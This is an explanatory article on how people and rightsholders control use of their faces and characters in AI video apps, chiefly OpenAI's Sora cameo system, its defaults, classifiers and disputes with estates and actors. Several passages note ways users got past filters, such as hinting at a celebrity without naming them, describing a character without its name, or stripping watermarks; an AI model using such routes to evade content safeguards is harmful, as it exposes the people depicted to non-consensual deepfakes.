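# How people and rightsholders control the use of their faces and characters in AI video and image apps

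## Who can set limits on what an AI video app makes?

AI video and image apps turn a written request, called a prompt, into a clip or picture. Many also accept a photo as a starting point. Their models are trained on huge numbers of pictures and videos, so they can often depict a famous actor or a cartoon character on request. They can also depict someone who isn't famous if given a photo or a short recording of that person.

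Every company that runs an AI video app bans some content itself, above all sexual images of children. Other limits depend on people outside the company. A woman may not want strangers making videos of her face, and the owner of a cartoon character may want to keep it out of other people's clips. A limit set by one of these outsiders is a third-party control. Sora, a social video app from OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), had such controls for both faces and characters. OpenAI launched it on 30 September 2025, and it has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. The image tools of OpenAI, Google and Meta raise the same problem, and the three companies handle it differently.

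### Four parties to one request

Suppose a greeting-card company has built a birthday-video service on Sora 2, the model that powered the Sora app, and a customer asks for a video of her friend Ben dancing with Pikachu. The customer is the user. The card company is the operator, a business that builds its own product on another company's model and can adjust some of the settings. It reaches the model through an API, the channel through which one company's software sends requests to another's. OpenAI, which makes and runs the model, is the provider. Ben and the company that owns Pikachu are third parties, who may never learn of the request. Ben is a likeness owner, the person whose face or voice would appear. Pikachu's owner is a rightsholder, the holder of copyright in a work or a fictional character.

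An operator that builds an app on OpenAI's API has limited control over what the app can make. According to rules quoted by a participant in the developer-forum thread *Sora 2 API*, the API rejected real people, copyrighted characters and, for the time being, any input image with a human face in it. It also restricted output to content suitable for under-18s. OpenAI promised a setting that would later lift the age restriction, but it promised no such setting for real people or copyrighted characters.

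Ben's agreement would not have helped either. A flat ban like this one protects third parties, but it is the provider's rule because no third party can lift it. Third parties have control only when their permission or refusal changes the outcome. The Sora app gave them that control through its "cameo" feature, with which people recorded their own likeness and chose who could use it. The API apparently had no equivalent, since the developer who opened the thread was asking whether OpenAI would bring the feature over.

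### Why a face and a character have different owners

Ben's interest is in his likeness, meaning his recognisable appearance or voice. In the United States, the law that comes closest to protecting it is the right of publicity. *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) defines this as a person's right to control commercial use of their name, image, voice and likeness. Thirty-five states had recognised the right by 2020.

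Copyright protects created works, which do not include a person's face. Even the copyright in a portrait photograph normally goes to the photographer, not the person pictured. Biometric Update's *UK performers seek right to challenge unauthorized deepfakes of their likeness* reports that the British government conceded in 2026 that copyright, performers' rights and data protection law give people in the UK limited protection but no general right over their own image. Fictional characters, however, are created works, and the copyright in them often belongs to a company that never employed the artist.

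The owners also worry about different things. Ben might fear humiliation or a fake that fools his bank, while a rightsholder has a brand to protect. In eWeek's *Sora 2 Can Generate Pikachu and Other Copyrighted Characters*, Alina Trapova, a copyright scholar at University College London, said that racist or misogynist clips damage a rightsholder's reputation, and gave a racist SpongeBob as an example.

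A clip of Walter White, the chemistry teacher Bryan Cranston played in the series *Breaking Bad*, shows both Cranston's own face and a character that belongs to a studio. The studio keeps its claim to the character even if Cranston agrees to the clip, and its permission alone does not cover new footage of him.

The provider has to decide whether its app may use a face or character when the owner has said nothing. Under an opt-in rule, the app blocks the use until the owner agrees, while under an opt-out rule, it allows the use until the owner objects. This default matters a great deal because most people have never told an AI company whether it may use their faces.

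Sora launched with an opt-in rule for faces and an opt-out rule for characters. OpenAI would not generate recognisable public figures without their permission, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*. The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that copyrighted material could appear unless its holders opted out. Meta tried an opt-out rule for faces in July 2026, when its Muse Image model came with a feature that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) described the backlash as a fight over whether people should have to opt out or companies should get consent first.

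### The checks a request goes through

A default takes effect only when software applies it. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image generator, gives the clearest account of how software does this. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and safeguards. Sora's checks followed much the same sequence as those for ChatGPT Images 2.0.

The app checks the prompt first. A classifier, a model that sorts text or images into categories, flags requests that appear to break policy, and the app refuses them before generation starts. If the user attached a photo, a second check covers the image. In Images 2.0, a "safety reasoning model" trained to reason about content policies checks the image and rechecks the text. At launch, Sora restricted uploads that showed a photorealistic person, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). By 23 March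 2026, it accepted them if the user attested to having the consent of everyone pictured, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). The app relied on the user's word and did not verify that those people had consented.

Some filtering can also happen in the next step, when the model generates the picture or video. In DALL·E 3, an earlier OpenAI image generator, ChatGPT rewrote the user's prompt before the image model received it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives the example of a request for LeBron James as a jockey, which ChatGPT changed to "a professional basketball player" as a jockey, so the user still got a picture, but not of LeBron James. For the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, OpenAI trained the model to steer requests that break the rules towards something harmless.

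The output monitor is the last check, and it examines the finished image or video before the user sees it. Videos have more to check than pictures. Sora's safety models reviewed frames, a transcript of the audio and text descriptions of the scene. Refusing a request before generation is called input blocking, and withholding a finished image or video is called output blocking. A provider needs both, because a prompt can produce a famous face without naming the person. Testers got DALL·E 3 to generate public figures by hinting at who they meant, and an early version sometimes drew a real celebrity when the prompt asked only for "a famous pop-star". OpenAI's response included a classifier that checked finished images for public figures.

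A provider can run all four of these checks under its own policy, without involving an owner. But it can also use an owner's recorded choice at several points, and what that choice can catch depends on where it is used.

A name blocklist checks prompts for listed names. OpenAI drew up its own lists of public figures and living artists for DALL·E 3, but a provider can also add people who ask. In March 2025, OpenAI announced an opt-out list for people its newer image generator might depict. Joanne Jang of OpenAI explained in Reservoir Samples' *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company did not want to judge who is important enough to protect. A list of names is cheap to run but easy to get round, for the reason DALL·E 3's testers found.

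With an account permission, an app doesn't have to guess whose face a user is asking for. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes how a person made a short video-and-audio recording in Sora to verify their identity and capture their likeness. The person then chose who could use the resulting cameo. OpenAI later renamed the feature, and its *Characters* page lists four settings: only me, people I approve, mutuals (users who follow each other), or everyone. When a user put a friend's cameo into a prompt, the app could look up the friend's setting.

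The third possibility is to match a face in the picture or video against a reference that the owner has supplied. YouTube scans new uploads for the faces of people who have enrolled and, as of November 2026, can block matches, according to Rijo (2026) in *Likeness detection*. Biometric Update's *TikTok taps Jumio for biometric verification in AI likeness detection rollout* describes a similar system that finds possible matches and leaves the enrolled person to review and report them. Both systems act when somebody uploads a video, which may come from another company's generator. The same comparison could run inside a generator's output monitor. It would work even when the prompt names nobody, but it would cover only people who have enrolled, and a face match is only probable.

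### When a request passes

OpenAI describes all of this in prose, but the logic fits in one line:

pass = P × C₁ × C₂ × … × Cₙ

P is 1 if the provider's policy, including any settings an operator can adjust, allows the request, and 0 otherwise. n is the number of owners the system recognises in the request. Each owner has a C, which is 1 if their choice allows this user to make this video and 0 if it forbids it. If an owner hasn't made a choice, C takes the default value, which is 1 under opt-out and 0 under opt-in. The request passes only if the product of P and every C is 1, so a single 0 blocks it. This formula is a simplification, because real classifiers produce scores and compare them with thresholds.

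An owner's permission, whether given or presumed, is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Suppose Ben has opened his cameo to everyone. His C is then 1 for every user, but a video of him being tortured still fails on P. OpenAI ran additional classifiers on Sora videos with real people in them, aimed at non-consensual nudity, graphic violence and material for fraud, and a cameo owner's consent did not switch these off. If a video uses more than one owner's face or character, it needs permission from all of them.

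When the system fails to recognise an owner, that owner's C never enters the product, which has the same effect as setting it to 1. The system therefore treats the owner as if he had agreed, even when the official default is opt-in. Something like this seems to have happened to Cranston. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reported that users made videos of him even though Sora had an opt-in policy for living people and he had not opted in. OpenAI called the videos "unintentional generations", according to The Decoder. It tightened the safeguards but kept the policy, which fits a failure of recognition better than a fault in the policy itself.

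Recognition can also err in the other direction, by blocking characters that nobody owns. About a week after launch, Sora was refusing requests for Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, which are both in the public domain, meaning their copyright has ended. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reports that a request for Dracula hanging out in Paris drew a warning about "similarity to third-party content". In terms of the formula, the system had added a C for an owner who does not exist. With a default of 0, such a request can never pass, because nobody can say yes.

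### A worked example

This example moves Ben and Pikachu from the card company's service to the Sora app, where Ben can record a choice. Axios reported in *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) that letting friends use one's likeness was part of the app's appeal from the first day. Ben has a cameo and has set it to mutuals. His friend Ana asks for a video of him dancing with Pikachu. In this example, Pikachu's owner has told OpenAI nothing, and the system recognises both Ben and Pikachu.

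A dance is harmless, so P is 1. Ana and Ben follow each other, so Ben's C is 1. The last factor depends on Pikachu's owner, who has said nothing. If characters are opt-out, as they were when Sora launched, that silence counts as 1, the product is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and Ana gets her video. If characters are opt-in, the silence counts as 0, the product is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, and the app refuses the same prompt, even though Ben still consents.

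The table below varies one fact at a time. The factors stand in the order policy, Ben, Pikachu's owner.

| What is different | Characters opt-out | Characters opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the case above | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, made | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, refused |
| Ben no longer follows Ana | 1 × 0 × 1 = 0, refused | 1 × 0 × 0 = 0, refused |
| Ana wants Ben maimed in the video | 0 × 1 × 1 = 0, refused | 0 × 1 × 0 = 0, refused |
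| Pikachu's owner has objected | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, refused | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, refused |
| Pikachu's owner has agreed | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, made | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, made |
| Ana describes Pikachu without the name, and no check recognises it | 1 × 1 = 1, made | 1 × 1 = 1, made |

The two rules give different results only in the top row, where the owner is silent and the system knows whose character it is. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, allowed for cases like those in the bottom row when he promised rightsholders more control. He warned in *Sora update #1* that some generations might "get through that shouldn't".

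### Timeline

- 3 October 2023: OpenAI published the system card for DALL·E 3. The system stripped public figures' names from prompts and screened finished images for their faces, whatever the people themselves might have wanted.
- 25 March 2025: OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) for a new image generator. The policy was much more permissive than DALL·E's, as Willison, in *Introducing 4o image generation*, pointed out: adult public figures could appear unless they opted out.
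- 30 September 2025: OpenAI launched Sora, with opt-in for faces and opt-out for copyrighted characters.
- 3 October 2025: Altman announced that rightsholders would get control over characters "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". The date comes from a press report that Currier (2025) quoted the following day.
- 7 to 10 July 2026: Meta launched Muse Image on a Tuesday and by Friday had withdrawn the feature that drew on public Instagram accounts, as Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, reported for Reuters.
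- 19 November 2026: TikTok announced the global rollout of its opt-in likeness detection, according to Báo Gia Lai's *TikTok phát triển công cụ phát hiện deepfake*. Eligible creators and public figures can enrol, politicians and political parties among them.

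## How did Sora let people control their own faces?

The Sora 2 model could have put Ben in a video without his help. OpenAI said in its launch post that the model could use footage of someone to insert them into any scene, with an accurate copy of their appearance and voice, and that this worked for "any human, animal or object". The app that OpenAI built around the model limited this to willing people. Ana could use Ben's face there only after Ben had made a cameo of himself, and he kept some control over it afterwards.

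### Recording a face

Several journalists made cameos while the app was still invite-only, and their accounts agree on the main steps. In *I tried Sora 2*, TechRadar's Lance Ulanoff says the process was quick and began moments after he signed in. The app filmed his upper body, asked him to repeat three numbers from the screen, and then had him look to the left and up. His first attempt failed. The gingham shirt he happened to be wearing became his default outfit in every video. Nicole Nguyen, whose Wall Street Journal column To Vima republished, also spoke three numbers and moved her head around. Within minutes she had a video of herself escaping from a pit of USB cords.

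The copies were good but not perfect. Nguyen's teeth and some of her expressions looked wrong. In Platformer's *OpenAI launches a social network*, the reviewer found his face and body surprisingly accurate, but the voice sounded like his own only some of the time. He thought that was still better than he could have expected from a few spoken words.

The recording was also the identity check. Axios reported on launch day that the instructions were there to prevent impersonation. OpenAI did not publish the details of the check, but this kind of test is usually meant to stop people from using old footage. Someone posing as Ben may have a video of him from a wedding or a work talk, but it won't show him reading out three numbers that have only just appeared on a screen, or looking up when the app tells him to. A good enough live fake might do both, so the check was not foolproof.

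None of the three reviewers mentions showing a passport or any other document, so a successful check tied the face in the recording to an account but did not establish the person's name. That was enough for Ben, who wanted to stop other people from using his face. The app only had to confirm that the person setting the rules was the person in the recording.

### Choosing who could use it

As soon as users finished recording, they chose who could put their face in videos: "only me", "people I approve", "mutuals" or "everyone". Ulanoff picked "only me" because he didn't want to appear in other people's videos, though he admitted that this was much of the app's appeal. Nguyen allowed a few friends. Sam Altman and the boxer and internet personality Jake Paul chose "everyone".

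The "Mutuals" setting had the least obvious consequences. On most social networks, following someone back only means that you'll see their posts. On Sora, if Ben had chosen "Mutuals", following someone back also let that person make videos of him, without the app asking him separately for permission.

Using an available cameo took little effort. Ulanoff chose Altman's from a scrolling list and described a scene at the Grand Canyon, with three lines of dialogue, in which Altman hands him a baby goat. Altman did not have to approve the scene because he had already let everyone use his cameo.

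Axios reported that Sora notified people when somebody used their cameo, and that they could then approve the use or delete the video. OpenAI's own posts describe a slightly different process, in which the owner of a cameo approved people in advance and could view and delete their videos afterwards. Nothing in them suggests that a video had to wait for the owner's approval. If OpenAI's description is accurate, Ben could object to a friend's video of him only after it was made.

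### Seeing, deleting and revoking

The most unusual part of the design let people see what others made with their faces. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), they could see every video that contained their cameo, including other users' unpublished drafts. The victim of an ordinary deepfake usually finds out only when somebody posts it, if at all. Ben could have found and deleted Ana's video of him while it was still an unpublished draft in her account. Nguyen concluded that people couldn't secretly make videos of her.

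This protection depended on Ben opening the app and looking. That was a small job for someone who shared a cameo with four friends, but someone who had chosen "everyone" and proved popular might have had hundreds of clips to review, all made before they had a chance to refuse.

If deleting the video wasn't enough, Ben could report it. OpenAI combined automated checks with human review, removed content or penalised users who broke the rules, and gave those users a chance to respond. The tools seem to have grown over time. In September 2025, OpenAI said users could report videos, profiles and comments, and could block someone from seeing their profile or sending them messages. By March 2026, OpenAI had added direct messages and cameos to what users could report, and blocking someone also stopped that person from using the blocker's cameo.

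Ben could also revoke access at any time, for one person or for everybody. Revoking access stopped new videos, but OpenAI described removing existing ones as a separate power, so Ben probably had to use both to get rid of the old ones too.

Neither power worked outside Sora. If Ana had already downloaded a clip, or a stranger had reposted it on TikTok, Ben's change of mind had no effect on that copy. OpenAI tried to limit such copies. According to its page on the feature, nobody could download a draft with a cameo in it, and published videos with cameos carried a watermark. Only ChatGPT Pro subscribers could download these videos without a watermark, and only if the sole cameo was their own. Nguyen found that the app also blocked downloads and screen recordings of videos with more than one person's cameo.

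But no app can stop someone from filming the screen with a second phone. Ulanoff described a "tsunami" of Sora videos on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube within days of the launch. 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits* reported that some people soon found ways to remove the watermark. OpenAI also embedded a digital signature in each file to record where it came from, and it kept internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. Those tools could help show that a clip of Ben was fake, but they could not delete it from other platforms, so Ben would have had to ask each one to take it down.

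### Controlling what a cameo did

At launch, the settings mainly let people choose who could use their cameo and gave them little control over what it did in a video. OpenAI let owners set some preferences, such as having the cameo always wear a fedora, and ran its own filters for nudity, violence and fraud. Otherwise, anyone with access could make the cameo do or say almost anything. People soon found their cameos voicing political views opposite to their own, according to 9to5Mac.

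In early October 2025, within a week of the launch, Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, announced that owners could now write instructions restricting what others did with their cameo. He gave two examples, "don't put me in videos that involve political commentary" and "don't let me say this word", and said that the company was still working to make the feature more robust. According to Mashable's *OpenAI's Sora 2 adds tools to prevent unauthorized deepfakes* (2025), Thomas Dimson of OpenAI's technical staff explained in a thread that the settings had separate places for preferences and restrictions. A preference was something like the fedora, while a restriction ruled a subject out. Nguyen suggested barring videos that showed you as a fan of a rival football team.

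This rule was harder for software to apply than an audience setting, which gives the same yes or no every time. To decide whether a scene is "political commentary", a model has to interpret Ben's sentence and then the scene. A speech for a named candidate is easy to classify, but Ben and the model may well disagree over a joke about the price of eggs. OpenAI did not explain in its public descriptions how it made these judgements or how often it got them wrong.

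Another weakness, which better software would not have fixed, was that owners had to think of a problem before they could write a rule against it. Katie Notopoulos, a journalist, opened her cameo to everyone and discovered that a stranger had made a video in which she appeared pregnant. The stranger's whole profile consisted of women with large pregnant bellies, and she recognised it as fetish content. Willison (2025), in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, called the problem intractable because there are so many fetishes that he couldn't imagine a classifier catching them all. A filter trained to find nudity would not flag the video, and few people would think to write "don't show me pregnant" in their settings before something like this had happened to them.

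OpenAI later partly addressed this by adding Strict mode, which limited changes to a person's appearance, kept them out of embarrassing or inappropriate scenes, and held features such as gender presentation and religion broadly constant. OpenAI presented it as a way for people to get this protection without writing each restriction themselves. A video that made someone look pregnant would plausibly have counted as a major change to her appearance. This is a better approach than listing fetishes because it protects the person's normal appearance without anyone having to guess the maker's motive.

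Strict mode was optional, though, and OpenAI is not quite consistent about whom it covered. On its page about the feature, OpenAI describes tighter guardrails "for users you don't follow", but in the next sentence it promises control no matter who is using the cameo. If the first description is right, Strict mode would have done nothing about a cruel video by a friend, even though an embarrassing clip from a classmate or an ex-partner can easily do more damage than one from a stranger.

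### Teenagers

OpenAI set tighter defaults for users under 18. The Sora 2 system card mentions limits on how others could use a teenager's likeness and protections against unwanted contact or discovery by adults. The app did not recommend teenagers' profiles to adults, and adults could not start a conversation with a teenager. Both rules also affected cameos somewhat, because an adult who never comes across a teenager's profile is less likely to become a mutual.

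A second layer of protection applied whatever age the user had given. When a classifier detected a possible minor in an uploaded image or cameo recording, Sora used tighter safety thresholds for everything it generated from that material, so it blocked videos at a lower risk score. This could have given some protection to a 15-year-old who had signed up as an adult.

OpenAI promised "stricter permissions" on teenagers' cameos in its launch post, but did not specify there or in the system card which of the four audiences a teenager could choose or which was the default. The parental controls it listed covered direct messages, scrolling and the personalised feed, but not who could use a child's face.

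### Photos and a promise

A cameo covered only people who were willing to install an app and record themselves, but many harmless uses involve people who would never do that. Nguyen, for example, gave Google's Gemini some childhood photos of herself and a friend, with the friend's permission, and got an invitation to their joint birthday party that showed the two of them blowing out candles together. Sora was at first meant to reject photos with people in them, but Ulanoff got it to animate a photo of an industry executive and make him run off a stage in fear. Ulanoff did not post the video because the executive had never agreed to it.

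By March 2026, Sora officially accepted photos of people if the user attested to having the consent of the people shown and the rights to upload the photo. The attestation about rights covers the photographer's copyright. In its safety post that month, OpenAI said it wanted to let people make videos from photos of family and friends.

The two routes gave the person in the video very different positions:

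| | Cameo | Uploaded photo |
|---|---|---|
| Who told OpenAI that the person agreed | The person shown | The user |
| Evidence | A recording with spoken numbers and head movements | The user's statement |
| Choice of who may use the likeness | Four audience settings | None described |
| View of other people's drafts | Yes | None described |
| Remedy | Revoke access, delete or report the video | Report the video |
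| Limits on content | Extra guardrails, with Strict mode as an option | Stricter than for cameos, and stricter again for children |

The attestation is weak even when nobody means any harm. Nguyen's column opens with a cousin who took a photo of her baby son from the family group chat, uploaded it to Meta AI and sent back a picture of the boy in an elf outfit, which she found both adorable and unnerving. Nguyen says her cousin meant well. He would probably have ticked a consent box without a second thought, because people assume their relatives won't mind. Users who do mean harm will tick the box too, and Sora had no way to tell them apart from users like him.

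The last row of the table shows that the people with the least control over their likeness got the strictest limits on content. OpenAI did not give a reason, but a likely one is that the content rules had to make up for the controls these people lacked in the rows above. If Sora made an ugly video from Ben's cameo, Ben could find it and delete it. Someone whose photo was used might never have used Sora, and would have no reason to look for the video. When the victim has little chance of undoing a mistake, it makes sense for the provider to refuse more requests in advance.

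OpenAI may also have been cautious because the feature was new. At launch, it had said it would refine Sora's safeguards as it learned how people used the model, and its March post presented photo uploads as something better guardrails had made possible. The extra strictness may therefore have been a starting point, though OpenAI did not say it would loosen the rules.

Stricter content rules are still only a partial substitute for consent. They can keep a photo of Ben out of a violent or sexual video. But Ben may not want to appear in AI videos at all, and a filter that looks for harm will allow a harmless video of him dancing. He could have stopped others from making that video with his cameo by choosing "only me", but whoever had a photo of him could decide whether to use it.

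### Pets, toys and a new name

At the end of October 2025, OpenAI extended cameos to things that have no likeness rights of their own. Users could turn a cat, a plushie or another favourite into a reusable character, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora* (2025). *OpenAI adds reusable 'characters' and video stitching to Sora* reports that users could also use illustrations and toys, and that OpenAI supplied some ready-made examples.

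The original identity check, which had people record themselves reading out three numbers, could not work for a plushie or a pet. Its absence hardly matters for a cat, but it matters more for the "original personas" in the title of Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* (2025), because an invented person may look very much like a real one. In that case, the app has to tell a drawing or a generated face from a photo of a real person without the recording used to verify human cameos.

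The same update added a leaderboard that included the most-used cameos. This gave users who wanted attention a reason to choose "everyone". Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had added restrictions for people who regretted that choice.

Cameo, a company that sells personal videos from celebrities, sued OpenAI for trademark infringement over the feature's original name, "cameo", arguing that it would confuse customers and dilute Cameo's brand. OpenAI replied that nobody could claim exclusive ownership of the word, but it had to rename the feature "characters" because of the case. Its launch posts from September 2025 now use the new name too.

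### The end of the app

In its safety post of 23 March 2026, OpenAI described the new photo uploads and the stricter setting for cameos, and said it would continue to strengthen Sora's guardrails. The next day, it announced that it was discontinuing Sora. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to simplify its product range, and that its partnership with Disney would also end.

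The reasons the press gave for the app's closure had little to do with likeness. According to IBC, Sora used so much computing power that other teams at OpenAI had less, and the company wanted to concentrate on areas such as coding tools and corporate customers. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* adds that the Sora team had proposed a new model that would make videos inside ChatGPT. Faced with the cost of training it, OpenAI decided to cancel video generation. A spokesperson, Kayla Wood, also cited growing demand for computing power and said the Sora researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. None of this suggests that failures in the cameo system forced OpenAI to close the app, or that the system worked well enough to be worth keeping for its own sake.

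The app and website stopped working on 26 April. Many of the videos were already elsewhere, where their owners' settings did not apply. In Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, a critic named Gregory says that Sora made it normal for people to be unsure about what they see in their timelines, and that "the consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone."

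The closure also raised the question of what would happen to the recordings. Nguyen had written that, despite the app's protections, it bothered her that OpenAI now held her digital twin. Revoking access to a cameo stopped other users from using it, but not OpenAI. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI promises to permanently delete "any data associated with your use of Sora". On a plain reading, that includes the face and voice recordings behind each cameo, but OpenAI does not mention them separately or give a date for the deletion. The deletion was to follow a final export period, which OpenAI said it might not be able to offer. There is no public confirmation that the data has been deleted.

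The export let users download the content they had created in Sora, some of which would have shown other people's cameos. OpenAI does not say whether the export left those videos out, or whether it included drafts, which the app had never let anyone download. If it included drafts with other people's cameos, Ana could have kept her unpublished videos of Ben, while Ben lost the screen where he could see and delete them.

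OpenAI kept the API open for longer and set 24 September 2026 as its closing date, but cameos did not continue because they were apparently available only in the Sora app.

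## How did Sora treat public figures and the dead?

The main risk for a private person like Ben was that somebody would upload a photo of him. A famous person was easier to copy, because the model could often produce her face and voice from her name alone. OpenAI banned this from the first day, but it did not apply the ban to famous people who had died.

### The rule for living celebrities

In the Sora 2 system card, OpenAI said the app would not make text-to-video clips of public figures and would block videos of any real person who had not consented through a cameo. This opt-in rule was stricter than OpenAI's rule for still images at the time, which let its image generator depict adult public figures unless they opted out. In its launch safety post, OpenAI said it was stricter with Sora in general because the videos were more realistic and added motion and sound.

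Celebrities who opened their cameos to everyone, as Jake Paul did, agreed to let other users make videos of them. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes one clip in which police confront Paul over a fake hit-and-run and another in which he causes a scene on a plane. Paul himself reportedly posted an AI video of himself having a meltdown at Starbucks. None of these videos broke the public-figure rule, because he had agreed in advance.

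In early October 2025, the Hollywood talent agencies Creative Artists Agency (CAA) and United Talent Agency (UTA) opted their clients out of Sora, and UTA called the app "exploitation, not innovation". A third agency, WME, told OpenAI to remove all its clients, according to TechRadar's *Sora 2 just ran into Hollywood's legal wall*. In theory, actors didn't need to opt out, because the app already blocked their faces by default. The agencies may have doubted that the block worked. They were also worried about their clients' creative work, and Sora allowed copyrighted characters at launch unless rightsholders opted out.

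An anonymous agency executive complained to The Hollywood Reporter that there was no formal process for opting out and that attempts had been "slow and cumbersome", according to The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora*.

### Why the dead were different

Sora's system card barred videos of real people without a cameo and made no exception for the dead. Taken literally, this excluded dead celebrities permanently, because making a cameo required a person to read three numbers aloud on camera. In practice, OpenAI allowed videos of them by default. Slashdot's *Sora's Controls Don't Block All Deepfakes or Copyright Infringements* reports that PC Magazine found the ban on public figures did not extend to dead celebrities, and that OpenAI considered such videos fair game. At first, OpenAI seems to have offered their families no way to block them.

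Users made many videos of dead public figures. Some were silly, such as Queen Elizabeth II rapping, which Fortune (2025) gives as a typical Sora video. Others showed Michael Jackson doing stand-up comedy and Stephen Hawking doing tricks in his wheelchair. PC Gamer describes a video of John F. Kennedy joking about the recent assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, and one of the basketball player Kobe Bryant aboard a helicopter, apparently the one in which he and his daughter died.

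Martin Luther King Jr. got some of the worst treatment. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) mentions fake videos of him stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from the police. Another showed him making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech, according to a Washington Post report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. following a request*.

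Families often learned of these videos from strangers who sent them. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, begged people on Instagram on 7 October to stop sending her AI videos of her father. Kelly Carlin-McCall, whose father was the comedian George Carlin, said she got emails about such videos every day and found it "overwhelming, and depressing", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025). Cameo owners could find and delete videos of themselves, but OpenAI described no such tool for relatives of the dead.

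### What OpenAI offered the families

OpenAI changed its position on 8 October. A spokesperson told Axios that there were "strong free speech interests" in letting users depict historical figures, but that the representatives or estate owners of a "recently deceased" public figure could ask OpenAI not to use that person's likeness. A fuller version of the statement in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* adds that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control".

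The company did not say what "recently" meant, although the definition would determine who was covered. Robin Williams, whose daughter had complained the day before, had been dead for eleven years, so a ten-year limit would have excluded him. King died in 1968, which most people would not call recent.

OpenAI nevertheless paused all videos of King eight days later, at the request of King, Inc., which manages his estate. Their joint statement of 16 October, quoted in No Film School's *Sora 2 Bans Celebrity Deepfakes After SAG, Bryan Cranston Complaints*, repeated OpenAI's offer to accept requests from "authorized representatives or estate owners", but without the word "recently". OpenAI may have dropped the cut-off, or it may have made an exception for King and worded the sentence loosely. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI resurrections of dead celebrities amuse and rankle*, published after the King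 decision, still describes the offer as one for the recently deceased. OpenAI does not appear to have said how many years count as recent.

According to the statement, estates could ask OpenAI to keep a likeness out of "Sora cameos". OpenAI presumably meant Sora videos in general, because King had never recorded a cameo and OpenAI paused every generation depicting him.

The word "paused" left open whether Sora would allow videos of King again. Engadget thought it implied a temporary suspension while OpenAI improved its guardrails for historical figures. NPR (2025) reported that OpenAI had also agreed to take down existing fake videos of King, but UATL (2025) noted that people could still find them across social media.

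Much less is public about how Sora treated Michael Jackson and Fred Rogers, the children's television presenter known as Mister Rogers. Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) says OpenAI cracked down on videos of public figures including Jackson, Rogers and King, "but only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union". It does not name the estates. OpenAI seems to have issued no joint statement for Jackson or Rogers as it did for King, so it is unclear what their estates asked for or when Sora began refusing to generate videos of them.

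For everyone else who had died, the default stayed the same. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law review article, noted that OpenAI still allowed depictions of celebrities as long as they were no longer alive. The October changes added only a way to object:

| | Living public figure | Dead public figure, at launch | Dead public figure, after the October statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody said anything | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
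| Who could change that | The person, by recording a cameo | Apparently nobody | A representative or estate owner, by asking OpenAI |
| Finer control | Choice of audience, preferences, deletion | None described | None described |

### Bryan Cranston's complaint

Bryan Cranston, as a living actor, should already have had the protection that King's estate had to ask for. When unauthorised videos of him appeared during Sora's invite-only launch, he reported them to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails After Pressure*. He said he was worried for himself and for all performers whose work and identity could be misused in this way.

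On 20 October 2025, OpenAI, Cranston and SAG-AFTRA released a joint statement with UTA, CAA and the Association of Talent Agents, which Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reproduces. OpenAI conceded that "some outputs" had contained Cranston's voice and likeness without his consent or payment. It expressed regret and said it had strengthened its guardrails for people who had not opted in. According to MacRumors, OpenAI also agreed to respond "expeditiously" to complaints.

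But OpenAI did not concede that its policy had been wrong. It said in the statement that it had required opt-in for voice and likeness from the start. NPR reported that the company had "announced" an opt-in policy, which makes it sound new, but the system card from launch day supports OpenAI's version. For living performers, the statement added an apology, stronger filters and a promise to deal with complaints "expeditiously". OpenAI did not set a deadline for doing so or specify how many videos it meant by "some outputs".

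Vitrina's *Bryan Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and Agents Applaud Fixes to Open AI's Sora 2* reports that Sam Altman repeated OpenAI's support for the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law against digital replicas made without consent.

According to the statement, all individuals had the right to decide "how and whether" Sora could simulate them, so Ben had it too. But Ben would have had only the report button when the software failed, whereas Cranston had a union and two large agencies to help him.

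### Hard cases

OpenAI's rules worked best when it was obvious whose likeness a video showed and who could speak for that person. Often it isn't.

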